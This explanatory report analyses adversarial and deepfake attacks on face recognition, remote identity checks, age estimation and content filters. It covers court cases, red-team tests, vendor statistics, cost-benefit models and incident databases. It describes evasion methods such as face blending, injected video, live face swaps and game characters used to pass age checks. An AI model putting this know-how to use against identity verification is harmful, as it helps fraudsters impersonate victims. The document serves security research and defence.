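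*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, distinguishes presentation attacks from injection attacks by whether the fake is introduced before or after the camera captures an image. A camera pointed at a screen often records ripple patterns, reflections or odd focus, which software can learn to recognise. An injected video may have none of these, so the company has to examine where it came from, and can look for software that imitates a camera or a whole phone. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* investigates another clue, the phone's movement. A handheld phone shakes slightly during a selfie, whereas a phone on a stand hardly moves.

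Reading the document's chip provides cryptographic assurance, which a picture of the document can't. This would make it much harder to substitute a portrait, but many remote checks have no access to the chip.

Wang, Luo and Lau examined 18 face-check kits for Android apps and found that 11 were insecurely designed or implemented. Some apps relied on results from the customer's own phone, which an attacker who controls the phone can change. Even a perfect face recognition model would not protect these apps. The attacks needed a photograph of the victim but no deepfake. In their talk, they also mention two men who got past a local bank's face check in 2019 and opened 76 fake accounts, but they don't explain how the men did it.

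An updated European standard for identity proofing requires independent tests of whether a product detects injected pictures. Passing such a test is weak evidence that the product resists computed adversarial examples, unless the testers also inject those.

### A red-team exercise

In December 2025, ATLAS added a case study of an attack that resembles the Shanghai fraud but was carried out as a security test. A red team (employees who attack systems to find weaknesses) at iProov, which sells biometric identity checks, used public pictures and widely available software to swap a target's face onto live video. They then fed the video to a financial app in place of the phone's camera signal. The liveness check raised no alarm, and the app accepted the false identity, according to *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (Mitchell, 2025).

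All this took place in a test environment during a simulated account opening. It shows that the method can work against at least one setup, so it belongs at most in the second of the four grades of evidence. Mitchell does not name the liveness product or say how many attempts failed. iProov also has a commercial interest, since it urges organisations to check whether their suppliers have been tested for injection attacks.

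In Shanghai, by contrast, the authorities prosecuted two people over an attack on a working government system, though outsiders know less about how the attack worked. ATLAS publishes both cases as case studies, so its entries can't be used to count crimes. Judging by the descriptions, neither case involved a computed perturbation. Face-swap software is meant to make the picture look like the target to both people and the model.

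### The Amsterdam bank accounts

A Dutch court judgment is better evidence than any of the press reports on Shanghai. In June 2026, the court convicted a 34-year-old Amsterdam man of fraudulently opening 47 accounts at the bank ABN AMRO, one more than Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) had reported from the trial in March. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, and has to pay the bank just over €13,000.

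Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* describes three methods from the judgment:

- a selfie that blended the man's face with the face on the identity document,
- a document onto which he had put another photograph of its owner, taken from social media or an earlier data leak,
- a document whose portrait blended his face with the owner's.

Some of the documents came from people who had answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent the supposed landlord a copy of their identification.

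Blending works because a face recognition model has to tolerate differences between two pictures of the same person, such as age, light and a new haircut. Suppose that two strangers' embeddings have a cosine similarity *s*, and that a blended picture has an embedding exactly halfway between them. Its similarity to each stranger is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+s}{2}}$$

If *s* is 0.10, the blend scores about 0.74 against both people. With a threshold of 0.60, the model would not match the two strangers to each other, but it would match the blend to either of them. Real blends do not fall exactly in the middle, and thresholds differ between models, so this example shows only why a single picture can match two people.

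This makes the Dutch fraud harder to classify than the Shanghai one. A model that matches a blended selfie to the victim's real document accepts a face that is partly someone else's. The man exploited this tolerance, but the reports describe him mixing recognisable facial features and don't mention a search for a pattern that the model would misread. When the portrait on the document was also a blend, both pictures contained his features, so there was little error in matching them.

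One of the accounts looks more suspicious. Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* reports, citing the prosecutors, that ABN AMRO began its investigation in May 2025 after an internal alert about an account whose passport showed a woman and whose selfie showed a man. A successful adversarial impersonation would look like this, because it makes a system match two faces that any person can tell apart. However, a blend could have had the same effect. The judge noted that the face shape, hair and beard in the pictures matched the defendant's, so a blended selfie could look like a man and still carry enough of the woman's features to score above the threshold. A gap in the bank's process may also have let the application through without a proper comparison. Running the two pictures through several other face recognition models would help separate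 these explanations, because a blend should score fairly high on most of them, while a change computed to fool one model usually works less well on others.

Police also searched the man's phone, the most likely place to find evidence of a computed attack. They found 39 identity documents and pictures of bank cards, and a method for bypassing Jumio, an AI-based identity verification service. He had also asked ChatGPT about evading banks' identity checks. Security.NL does not describe the Jumio method, so a computed attack remains possible, but nothing in the judgment as reported suggests one.

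An adversarial example would in principle have been useful to him. He wanted his own face to match a stranger's document, a kind of impersonation that researchers have attempted with printed glasses. But the adversarial change would have had to transfer to the bank's unknown model, while a face-editing tool gave him a picture that also looked reasonable to a person.

He may not have made the pictures himself. He told the court that he had answered a TikTok post about easy work, and that someone called "Mick" had offered him cryptocurrency for photos and videos of himself, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam man opened nearly 50 bank accounts*. Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* reports that in March the judges postponed their verdict and ordered a closer examination of the phone to test his claim that he had learned of the crimes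 only in late September 2025. They convicted him despite this claim. Police later arrested a second suspect, a 38-year-old man from Almere, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Man (38) verdacht van oplichting bank blijft langer vastzitten*.

The case belongs in the fourth grade, use with measured harm. The harm was greater than the €13,000, because criminals posing as bank staff used the accounts in scams and several victims lost money.

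### The arrest in Murcia

In August 2026, Spanish police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who had allegedly tried 38 times to obtain digital signature certificates in the names of more than 30 real people. Such a certificate lets its holder sign documents online, so he could have used it for further fraud. According to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA*, he appeared on video calls with a forged identity card, used software to change his face to match its photo, and used coloured lamps to imitate the card's security features.

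During one call, the software lagged and his real face appeared for about a second in front of the company's security staff. The company's reports of numerous fraudulent requests had started the investigation. Police also traced his payments and more than 320 phone lines, most of them registered under stolen identities.

Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026) treats the case as an injection attack. The police account does not use that term, but the term fits the faked face, because the company received an altered video instead of the camera's own picture. The forged card was a presentation attack, because he physically held it up to the webcam. A company that tested for only one type of attack would have missed either the altered video or the forged card.

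Police have not revealed how many of the 38 attempts succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026), so the case gives no success rate. It is still good evidence that a criminal used live face swaps on a working service (the third grade). The man remains a suspect, and the charge is forging official documents.

A computed perturbation would have been of little use on these calls. Company staff were watching, and a change that affects only a model's output would not have persuaded them. If software also compared the face with the card, both showed the same false face. Live video would also make the perturbation harder to compute. At 25 frames a second, a program has 40 milliseconds to alter each frame, and the suspect's software was already having trouble keeping up. An attacker could avoid that delay by preparing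 one pattern in advance and applying it to every frame, but the pattern would have to work despite movement and video compression.

### Failed selfies by the million

Police reports cover the few people who get caught. Companies that run identity checks see far more attempts, but they also sell products to stop them. One of these companies, Persona (2026), analysed about 27 million selfies that its software had rejected in early 2026 for reasons related to fraud. All the figures are the company's own claims.

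| How the selfie arrived | Without AI content | With AI content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation attack | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injection attack | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

More than three quarters of the attempts involved no AI-made or AI-altered face, and attackers who injected video were nearly three times as likely to use a recording of a real person as an AI selfie. Persona said many of those recordings come from people whom fraudsters trick or pay, and the Dutch defendant described his own role in roughly the same way. Persona also reported in early 2025 that online markets sold packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12, which leaves fraudsters little reason to generate fake faces or adversarial images.

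Persona's report lists "noise injection" among the techniques that the most sophisticated attackers apply to injected AI selfies to avoid detection. This is the closest the report comes to describing an adversarial example. Persona doesn't say how often attackers used it, but if they used it only on injected AI selfies, it affected at most 3.5% of the rejected attempts. The noise could come from an optimisation procedure, but plain noise might also hide the traces that image generators leave, just as plain noise got pornographic adverts past filters on Tieba.

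These figures are a poor guide to successful fraud, because the sample contains only failed attempts. The Tieba study had the opposite bias, since it collected only adverts that at least one detector had missed. An adversarial example that fooled Persona's software completely would not appear in the table, and one that fooled only the detector for AI content would appear in the wrong column. The count also treats every attempt equally, so a gang that submits the same crude picture 100,000 times outweighs a thousand careful fraudsters. Some of the 27 million may be honest customers, because Persona treats every rejected selfie as fraudulent.

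Persona's table separates how a picture reaches the system from what it contains, a distinction the word "deepfake" tends to blur. The Shanghai men injected animated photographs, while the Spanish suspect combined an altered face with a physical forgery. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a taxonomy meant to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud, according to *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026). If companies adopt a shared taxonomy with a separate category for computed changes, find a way to recognise those changes, and publish counts by category, it will be easier to tell whether they are becoming more common.

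### Video-game characters and age checks

Age estimation is easier to fool than an identity check because any adult face will do. The software estimates an age from the picture and does not compare the face with a document.

In 2025, users in the UK reportedly passed age checks on Reddit and the chat service Discord by showing the camera a realistic video-game character. If the software estimated an age of 35 for a character who looked 35, the age model worked correctly, but the liveness check failed to detect that the face was not a live person's. The reports are evidence that members of the public used this method, but they do not show how many people tried it or how often it failed.

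In *X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026), Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari of the Politecnico di Milano tested the idea on the companies that check ages for pornographic websites in Europe. Ten of the 15 companies they identified estimate age from a selfie. The researchers either pointed the phone's camera at a screen or used one of two methods to replace the camera's signal, and recorded whether they passed the check within three attempts.

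| What the check received | Companies that accepted it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Photograph of an adult | 4 |
| Video-game character | 4 |
| Three-dimensional face model | 7 |
| Recorded video of an adult | 8 |
| Live face swap | 8 |
| Live video with a face filter, such as a beard or added age | 9 |

The same four companies accepted both a video-game character and a still photograph, so the game's realism and movement gave no advantage over an ordinary portrait. Three of these companies accepted every kind of picture by every route.

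Replacing the camera's signal (injection) worked on more companies than showing the camera a screen (presentation). The two injection methods succeeded with nine and seven companies, and presentation succeeded with five. Two companies flashed a random sequence of colours and checked the reflection on the face. Neither accepted a recording, which can't reflect colours chosen after it was made. Both accepted a live face with a filter over it, possibly because the real face underneath still reflected the light.

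These are numbers of companies, not success rates. A trick that works 30% of the time has a 66% chance of working at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66), and the table would show it as a success. The high figure for filters may not apply to children, because the researchers had already passed the checks legitimately and presumably wore the filters themselves. If a check passes an adult with a false beard, the software accepts altered video, but a beard may not make a 13-year-old look 18. A filter that replaces the whole face would be more likely to work for a child. The study lists eight kinds of picture but reports results for only six.

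None of the six required a computed adversarial example. A face filter is closest to obfuscation because the user picks a visible change, but it can also fool people. A perturbation that raised a teenager's estimated age might pass a liveness check more easily, because the video would still show a real, moving face. But the teenager would have to inject the altered video, and someone who can inject video can use a recording of an adult instead.

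Many users could also avoid the check altogether. Lavermicocca and colleagues found age checks on 69 of 154 popular pornographic websites when they connected from the UK, 38 from France and only four from Italy. They counted websites rather than visits, so the study does not show what share of viewers meet a check.

Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, accepts part of the criticism. Its chief executive, Robin Tombs, said in 2026 that it was easier than ever for a digitally literate teenager to work out a simple injection attack, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes are a threat to age assurance*. Yoti's answer is to verify the source of the video as well as the face, since generated faces may eventually become indistinguishable from real ones. This would also stop an injected adversarial example without having to recognise the perturbation, but not one worn in front of a genuine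 camera or shown to it.

Yoti has publicly challenged a separate study by academics at the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of California, Irvine, and invited an independent audit of its platform. The Milan results can't settle that dispute because the researchers replaced the names of the 15 companies in their study, including Yoti, with codes, so readers can't tell which results, if any, are Yoti's. An audit would be most informative if it reported separate results for screens and injected video, gave the number of attempts, and tested altered pictures of under-18s as well as adults.

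## What stands between a laboratory attack and a deployed system

A laboratory success rate measures only one of the steps an attack needs to cause harm. The attacker first has to learn enough about the model to compute the change. The altered picture then has to still work after being resized or captured by a camera, get past the system's other checks, and reach somebody before the platform removes it. Even then, the attack adds to the harm only if a simpler method would not have worked as well.

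| Barrier | Posting a forbidden picture | Reposting listed material | Walking past a camera | Photo cloaking | Remote identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Secret, but similar to public models | Hashing software often available | Secret | Secret, and may change later | Secret |
| Feedback | Post stays up or disappears | Upload succeeds or fails | None from a watchlist camera | None | Accepted or rejected |
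| Changes to the picture | Resizing, recompression | Resizing, recompression | Printing, light, distance, pose | Alignment, resizing | Video compression, camera noise |
| Other layers | Hash list, account checks | Classifiers, sometimes audio matching | Other cameras | Unaltered photographs in the database | Document, liveness and injection checks |
| People who may notice | Reviewers, other users | Reviewers, other users | Guards | Whoever runs the search | Sometimes staff |
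| Price of failure | The post or the account | The post or the account | Being stopped | Being found | Rejection, possibly prosecution |
| Simpler method | Blur, noise or no disguise | Cropping, re-recording | A mask or umbrella | Posting no photographs | A photograph or video of the victim |

In most of these settings, attackers give up little by using the simpler method. Photo cloaking is the exception, because the simpler method is to stop posting photographs. This may be why it is the only setting where many people have downloaded a tool that computes adversarial examples.

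Most research leaves out most of these barriers. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues wrote that the vast majority of papers are about a neural network on its own. When they evaluated the security of a machine-learning product in large-scale use, they found that attackers had options besides adversarial examples.

### Access to the model and its answers

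In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 271 people who work on AI systems in industry what outsiders could see and do. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, where an outsider can obtain the model and submit inputs to it. Another 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. The researchers also compared the number of queries these systems allow with the number that 11 published black-box attacks need.

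| Queries open to an outsider | Share of practitioners | Published attacks that need this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |

The other 19.1% gave no answer. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, because few systems set their query limit at the number most of the attacks need. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a system that allows a million queries also allows 500. At least 24% of the systems allow enough queries for an attack that needs 1,000.

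The answers are self-reported and come from industries such as healthcare, cybersecurity and car-making, so they are at best a rough guide to social media platforms and face recognition. A limit per account also does little against someone with many accounts. If a forum let each account upload 100 pictures, the 1,314 accounts behind the largest Tieba campaign could have uploaded 131,400.

The quality of feedback matters as much as the quantity. An advertiser whose picture disappears can't tell whether a classifier, a hash list, an account check or another user's complaint was responsible. Apruzzese and colleagues call some systems "invisible" because attackers may get no usable response and may not even know that machine learning was involved. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection, where outsiders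 have neither the model nor a way to query it.

An attacker without access to a model's gradients can still compute an adversarial example. If the attacker can see the model's outputs, they can make random changes and keep the best, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out. Otherwise, they can craft the example on a surrogate model and try to transfer it to the target. The 2026 attacks on vision-language models suggest that, for images, public surrogates have made keeping a model secret less of a barrier than it was a few years ago.

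### Changes to the picture on the way in

Small computed changes to an image are fragile. In a talk, Hammel showed an altered picture of a stop sign that a model read as a 50 speed limit sign with 99.9% confidence. When he photographed the picture with a smartphone, the model read it as a stop sign again, with 97.6% confidence. In face recognition, just aligning the face before comparing it more than halved the protection from a standard photo cloaking method.

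An attacker who knows what will happen to the picture can account for it when calculating what to change. The printed glasses and the better cloaking methods were designed this way. This usually requires a larger change, and Hammel likewise recommends bigger stickers to resist noise. People notice larger changes more easily, so overcoming this barrier often makes human reviewers more likely to catch the attack.

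### Facebook's layers and the cost of an account

Facebook's spam detector has four layers, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Meta. The early layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, including the repeated queries that a black-box attack needs. Every layer combines machine learning with other techniques. Most research on adversarial examples focuses on attacking deep learning models, which are most useful in the last layer, and few events reach that layer. The verdict depends on several layers and is delayed, so the attacker can't easily work out which input caused it.

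Apruzzese and colleagues add that only a small portion of malicious actions get past the detector, and that these take huge effort. Outsiders can't check this claim. It is also about spam, and a company can have a strong system for one kind of abuse and a weak one for another, as the thousands of nudify adverts on Meta's platforms show.

Attackers also lose accounts and time to these layers. An engineering manager quoted by Facebook (2015) explained that spammers abandon campaigns that stop making money. The company therefore made developer accounts scarce, asked for more verification and tried to detect spam sooner. He also advised that changing the product often works better than a spam classifier. None of these measures depends on recognising an altered picture.

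Phishing works in a similar way. A phishing site becomes useless once it is on a blocklist, and most attempts fail anyway, as Apruzzese (2022) noted in a talk. Phishers carry on, which suggests that the few successes pay for the failures. Some attackers are also professionals. Stein and colleagues described Facebook's opponents as well funded, with skilled full-time staff and access to global networks of infected computers. Such groups could afford to compute adversarial examples if the return were high enough.

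### What attackers do instead

In July 2022, the commercial phishing detector that Apruzzese and colleagues studied could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to sort by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers picked out 100 evasive pages, which relied on tricks that phishers have known for decades, such as blurred logos. These were only about 2% of the screenshots examined, so ordinary variation among pages caused this detector far more trouble than deliberate evasion did.

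The sample of 9,000 pages excludes any page that the detector confidently called harmless. It may therefore miss attacks that maximise a model's error, since these tend to produce confident wrong answers.

A 2021 contest gives a better idea of how much effort evasion takes. Participants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not inspect, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. A criminal may well care more about time than about a few hundred queries. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. Their results show that expertise can be enough, though two teams are too few to show that it generally beats computation.

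Researchers rarely measure how much money and work an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, and classed 88 as work on adversarial machine learning. Three of the 88 gave a cost in money, which covered only expenses, and none measured the work people put in. Papers on attacks usually counted queries instead.

According to a comment quoted on the poster by Apruzzese and colleagues, the main expense may be building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable signature, rather than queries and computing time. This matters most for large campaigns, since a platform that learns to spot the signature can remove every picture that carries it.

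A knowledgeable attacker can also exploit the system around the model. *Attacks against machine learning* describes a spammer who noticed that Gmail displayed only the last of several attachments of the same kind. The spammer added an invisible first part full of reputable web domains, which the classifier took into account but the reader never saw. The spammer didn't have to compute anything, and a classifier trained to resist small perturbations would probably have been fooled too.

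Changes that help an attack evade the software can make it less effective on people, who are the real target of phishing and adverts. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), Yuan, Hao and colleagues tested this on 470 participants. Half judged legitimate pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half judged legitimate pages, pages the researchers had altered to fool their own detector, and some of the 100 pages found in 2022.

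Three of the four laboratory alterations, including adding a background image and making the typed password visible, deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing did. The fourth, adding typing errors, made people recognise the page as phishing more often. People also recognised the real evasive pages more easily than ordinary phishing. The blurred logos and other tricks could be the reason, but those pages came from a different source and imitated fewer brands, so the phishers may simply have done worse work. Unlike most victims, the participants knew they were looking for phishing.

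Crude evasion has a drawback that success rates against software don't measure, and a subtle computed change might avoid it.

### A simple model of harm

A formula can bring these barriers together. The extra harm *H* from a computed attack is

$$H = N \times P \times E \times h - H_{\text{alt}}$$

Here *N* is the number of attempts, *P* is the chance that an attempt passes every layer, *E* is the number of people who see the result before its removal, and *h* is the average harm per viewing. The last term is the harm that the cheapest other method would have done. If *H* is negative, the other method would have done more harm, so the computed attack gives the attacker no advantage.

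Suppose a fraudster posts 2,000 pictures advertising a scam and can either compute an adversarial change to each one or just blur it. The number is invented.

| | Computed change | Plain blur |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures posted | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Chance of not matching the hash list | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of fooling the classifier | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of passing the account checks | 30% | 30% |
| Chance of getting past human review | 50% | 50% |
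| Pictures that get through | 216 | 135 |
| Views per picture before removal | 500 | 500 |
| Average loss per view | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total loss to victims | $21,600 | $13,500 |

A paper would report an 80% success rate, but in this example 10.8% of the pictures get through, and the computation adds $8,100 to the victims' losses. Even if the fraudster keeps all of that money, a tool that costs $10,000 to build would not pay for itself. It would pay for itself in a campaign ten times as large, as long as the platform did not learn to recognise the tool's output.

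In the same example, making the classifier as good against computed changes as against blur would save $8,100, while removing pictures twice as fast would save $10,800 and also work against blurred pictures. Where undisguised adverts already get through, as they have on Meta's platforms, *H*<sub>alt</sub> may be nearly as large as the rest of the formula, in which case the computed change adds almost nothing.

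Multiplying the four percentages is correct only if passing one layer says nothing about the chance of passing the next. In general, each factor has to be the chance of passing a layer given that the picture has passed the earlier ones:

$$P = p_1 \times p_{2|1} \times p_{3|1,2} \times p_{4|1,2,3}$$

On many platforms, human review is not independent of the classifier, because a reviewer sees only the pictures about which the classifier is unsure. If a computed change fools the classifier completely, the picture reaches a reviewer only if a user reports it, and the last factor rises from 50% to nearly 100%. Losses from the computed pictures then double to about $43,200. If blurred pictures still go to a reviewer because the classifier is unsure about them, the computation adds about $29,700 instead of $8,100.

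The dependence can also help the defender, because a pattern strong enough to fool the classifier may look so odd that more users report it. From the four separate percentages alone, we can conclude only that *P* is no higher than the smallest of them, here 30%. Measuring *P* itself requires testing the whole system with the same pictures.

### When a 5% chance is enough

Barriers that cut a success rate to 5% do not necessarily make a system safe. If an attacker has a 5% chance each time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is

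$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$$

On average, one success takes 20 attempts. If each failure loses the attacker a $5 account (an invented price), a success costs about $100. Someone who earns a few dollars per advert would lose money at that rate, but it is cheap for someone who wants to open a bank account in another person's name. The suspect arrested in Murcia had allegedly tried 38 times.

The attack's chance of success falls considerably, to 23%, if a phone or bank locks the user out after five attempts.

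The benefit of repeated attempts depends on whether their outcomes are independent. In the tests with printed glasses, some impersonations worked nearly every time and others hardly ever. Suppose that an attack always works for one pair of faces in 20 and never for the other 19. The average success rate is 5%, but a fraudster who keeps attacking the same victim has a 5% chance of success however often he tries. If he has 50 stolen identities and tries each once, his chance of at least one success is about 92%. A cap on attempts per identity would not stop him, but a check for the same phone or the same face behind many applications might.

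Someone trying to avoid recognition has the opposite problem, because they fail if a single camera recognises them. If they have a 95% chance of evading each camera and the cameras' errors are independent, they have only an 8% chance of passing 50 cameras unrecognised.

### Whether to fix the weakness before anyone exploits it

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (AIES 2025) that most applications have no immediate need for models that resist adversarial examples. Training such "robust" models can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. They also usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, which must be weighed against the protection they offer.

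Let *A* be the accuracy of an ordinary model and *p* the share of inputs that are attacks. An ordinary mistake costs *c*<sub>n</sub>, and a successful attack costs *c*<sub>a</sub>. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, while the robust model gets attacks wrong only as often as other inputs. Solving their equation gives the most accuracy *z* that a robust model can afford to lose, leaving aside the cost of training:

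$$z = \frac{c_a\,p\,A}{c_n(1-p) + c_a\,p}$$

In their example, the ordinary model is 95% accurate, 1% of inputs are attacks and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. The robust model is then worth using if it is at least 94.05% accurate, which is 0.95 percentage points below the ordinary model. If a successful attack is ten times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the threshold falls to about 86.3%. If only one input in 100,000 is an attack, the robust model can be only about 0.01 points less accurate than the ordinary one, even when a successful attack is ten times as harmful.

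The last of these is probably closest to the present, since hardly anyone has documented a computed attack on the systems in this field. The assumption about the robust model is also generous, because the network that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist attacks still misclassified more than half the images under their strongest attack.

Raff and colleagues prefer cheaper measures. A company can limit who may submit inputs, for instance by requiring a credit card. It can also retrain its model regularly so that old attacks stop working, and check a random sample of decisions by hand to estimate how many are attacks. Raff and colleagues reviewed eight supposedly real-world cases and found that robust models would have helped most where attackers could get hold of the model, either through data theft or because the company ships it to customers, as makers of antivirus software do. The weakness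 in the Shanghai tax fraud was not in the face recognition model, and they recommend addressing it by registering people in person and giving them a cryptographic key.

Part of their argument is out of date. They cite a 2021 study in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of the model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% in the white-box case. The team that attacked vision-language models in 2026 got all its altered nude pictures past two commercial detectors without access to either. That result covers only two services, and other such attacks may still fail, but 33% is no longer a safe upper limit.

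Grosse and colleagues put more weight on prevention. They found that the conditions for all six kinds of attack they studied, including evasion, exist in practice, and concluded that systems need defences. They recommend that security assessments not depend on settings that a company can easily change, such as a query limit. They found no link between companies' access rules and how much their staff knew about security, and take this as a sign that regulation is needed to prevent future incidents. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names evasion and requires measures against it "where appropriate". Grosse and colleagues consider this qualification crucial because not every attack is possible on every system.

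The two positions are closer than the title of the AIES article suggests. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their other defences, adversarial examples will eventually become the easiest form of attack. They want every company to include robustness in its long-term plans, and think governments, banks and suppliers of widely used models should make it a priority now. Remote identity checks for banks clearly fall within that group, while a filter for pornographic adverts mostly does not.

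How safe it is to wait for the first attacks before responding remains in dispute, and depends largely on whether the defender can repair the damage afterwards. A platform can retrain its filter and delete the pictures with little loss. But a bank that discovers a weakness in its face comparison may already have opened accounts for criminals, and a phone maker has to get an update onto millions of devices. Waiting is also riskier when many companies use the same model or similar ones, because an attack that works on one company may work on the rest before any of them has responded.

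## How far the absence of known attacks can be trusted

Apart from photo cloaking, there appears to be no confirmed case of anyone outside research using a computed adversarial example against content moderation or face recognition. The absence of known cases is fairly good evidence that such attacks are rare where they would leave victims and police records, as in bank fraud. It is much weaker evidence that they are rare where pictures evade a filter or people evade a camera, because hardly anyone would notice those attacks, and whoever did would have little reason to publish them. When Apruzzese and colleagues presented their paper in 2023, they answered "We cannot prove it (yet)" to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

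### Who would notice, and who would publish

A filter that misses a forbidden picture raises no alarm, because it has classed the picture as harmless. If a user complains, a moderator deletes the picture and usually has no reason to investigate why the filter failed. When a watchlist camera fails to match a face, the operator has no sign that the person is on the list. A false match at a bank is easier to discover, because someone eventually loses money.

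A company that does notice an odd failure may not be able to identify the cause. Interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) showed that practitioners lacked the tools to detect or respond to attacks on their models. Only six of the 28 were ready to assign staff to building robust models, according to Raff and colleagues. Companies may be better equipped now than they were in 2020.

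Companies also seldom publicise their own failures. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. Those filings are for investors, so a fooled filter belongs in them only if it could cost the company serious money. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

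Outsiders who find a weakness may have no way to report it. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found no channel for reporting vulnerabilities at 96 of them (36%). Only 48 companies mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Of the policies that addressed adversarial examples, 80% accepted reports of them. But such reports come mainly from researchers, so even a complete set would reveal weaknesses more often than criminal use of them.

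The following figures are invented, but they show how much these gaps matter.

| | Picture that a filter misses | Bank account opened with a false face |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody notices the failure | 20% | 80% |
| They work out that the input was computed | 5% | 25% |
| They publish it | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that one attack becomes public | 0.1% | 10% |
| Attacks before an empty record becomes unlikely | About 3,000 | 29 |

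If each attack has a chance *q* of becoming public and the attacks are independent, the chance that *n* attacks leave no public record is

$$(1-q)^n$$

The last row gives the number of attacks at which this chance falls to about 5%. Attacks in one campaign are not independent, because a company that fails to recognise the method once will probably keep missing it. A real record could therefore stay empty through more attacks than the table shows.

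### What the incident databases contain

In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient computations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* still cited the group in 2026 for the lack of evidence of such attacks in network intrusion, but that citation does not add a new search for incidents.

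The 2022 search covered less than half of what the database now contains. It held over 750 incidents in September 2024 (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024) and more than 1,500 entries by July 2026 (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, 2024, since updated).

The editors index existing reports, mostly from the press, so an attack that nobody has written about cannot appear. Coverage also depends on a few contributors. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the top seven submitters supplied more than 70% of the incidents, although one of the seven is "Anonymous", which may stand for many people. Most of the incidents involved systems from American companies, which is a serious gap for this subject because the Tieba adverts, the Shanghai tax fraud and the claim about 19 unlocked phones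 all come from China.

Piao and colleagues examined 320 of the database's incidents up to December 2024, all involving companies in their sample. Fewer than 10% fell into the categories that include model theft and adversarial examples. This gives a rough upper limit on the share that involved adversarial examples, but the categories are broad enough that the share could be zero.

Counting database entries labelled as adversarial examples would not give a reliable number of attacks, because the label is sometimes applied to other methods. AVID, which has more than 1,500 entries, files the Shanghai fraud under "Adversarial Example", although the men used animated photographs of the people they were impersonating.

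MITRE ATLAS is much smaller and more detailed, but its case studies include security exercises as well as crimes. The number of case studies is also uncertain. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) gives 33 in September 2025, while Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* gives 42. Bieringer and colleagues list 31 for July 2026. That figure is probably out of date, since *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a single project had added more than 20 case studies by spring 2026.

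Vectra AI calls all 42 case studies "incident analyses", which is misleading because at least two describe tests by red teams. Those are the ones in which somebody appears to have computed an adversarial example.

| ATLAS case study | Who did it | Computed adversarial example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a commercial face identification service | MITRE's own red team | Apparently |
| Attack on a Microsoft Azure service | A red team | Yes |
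| Face swap against a financial app | iProov's red team | No |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Criminals | No |

PromptRiskDB's copy of the ATLAS record, *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures*, labels the first case an "Exercise". MITRE's team put something physical in front of the camera to try to make the service return a particular wrong identity. In the Azure case, the red team had the target model and its data. It prepared the altered inputs offline and then used them successfully on the production system, according to PromptRiskDB. Both cases are tests on a commercial service, the second of the four grades of evidence.

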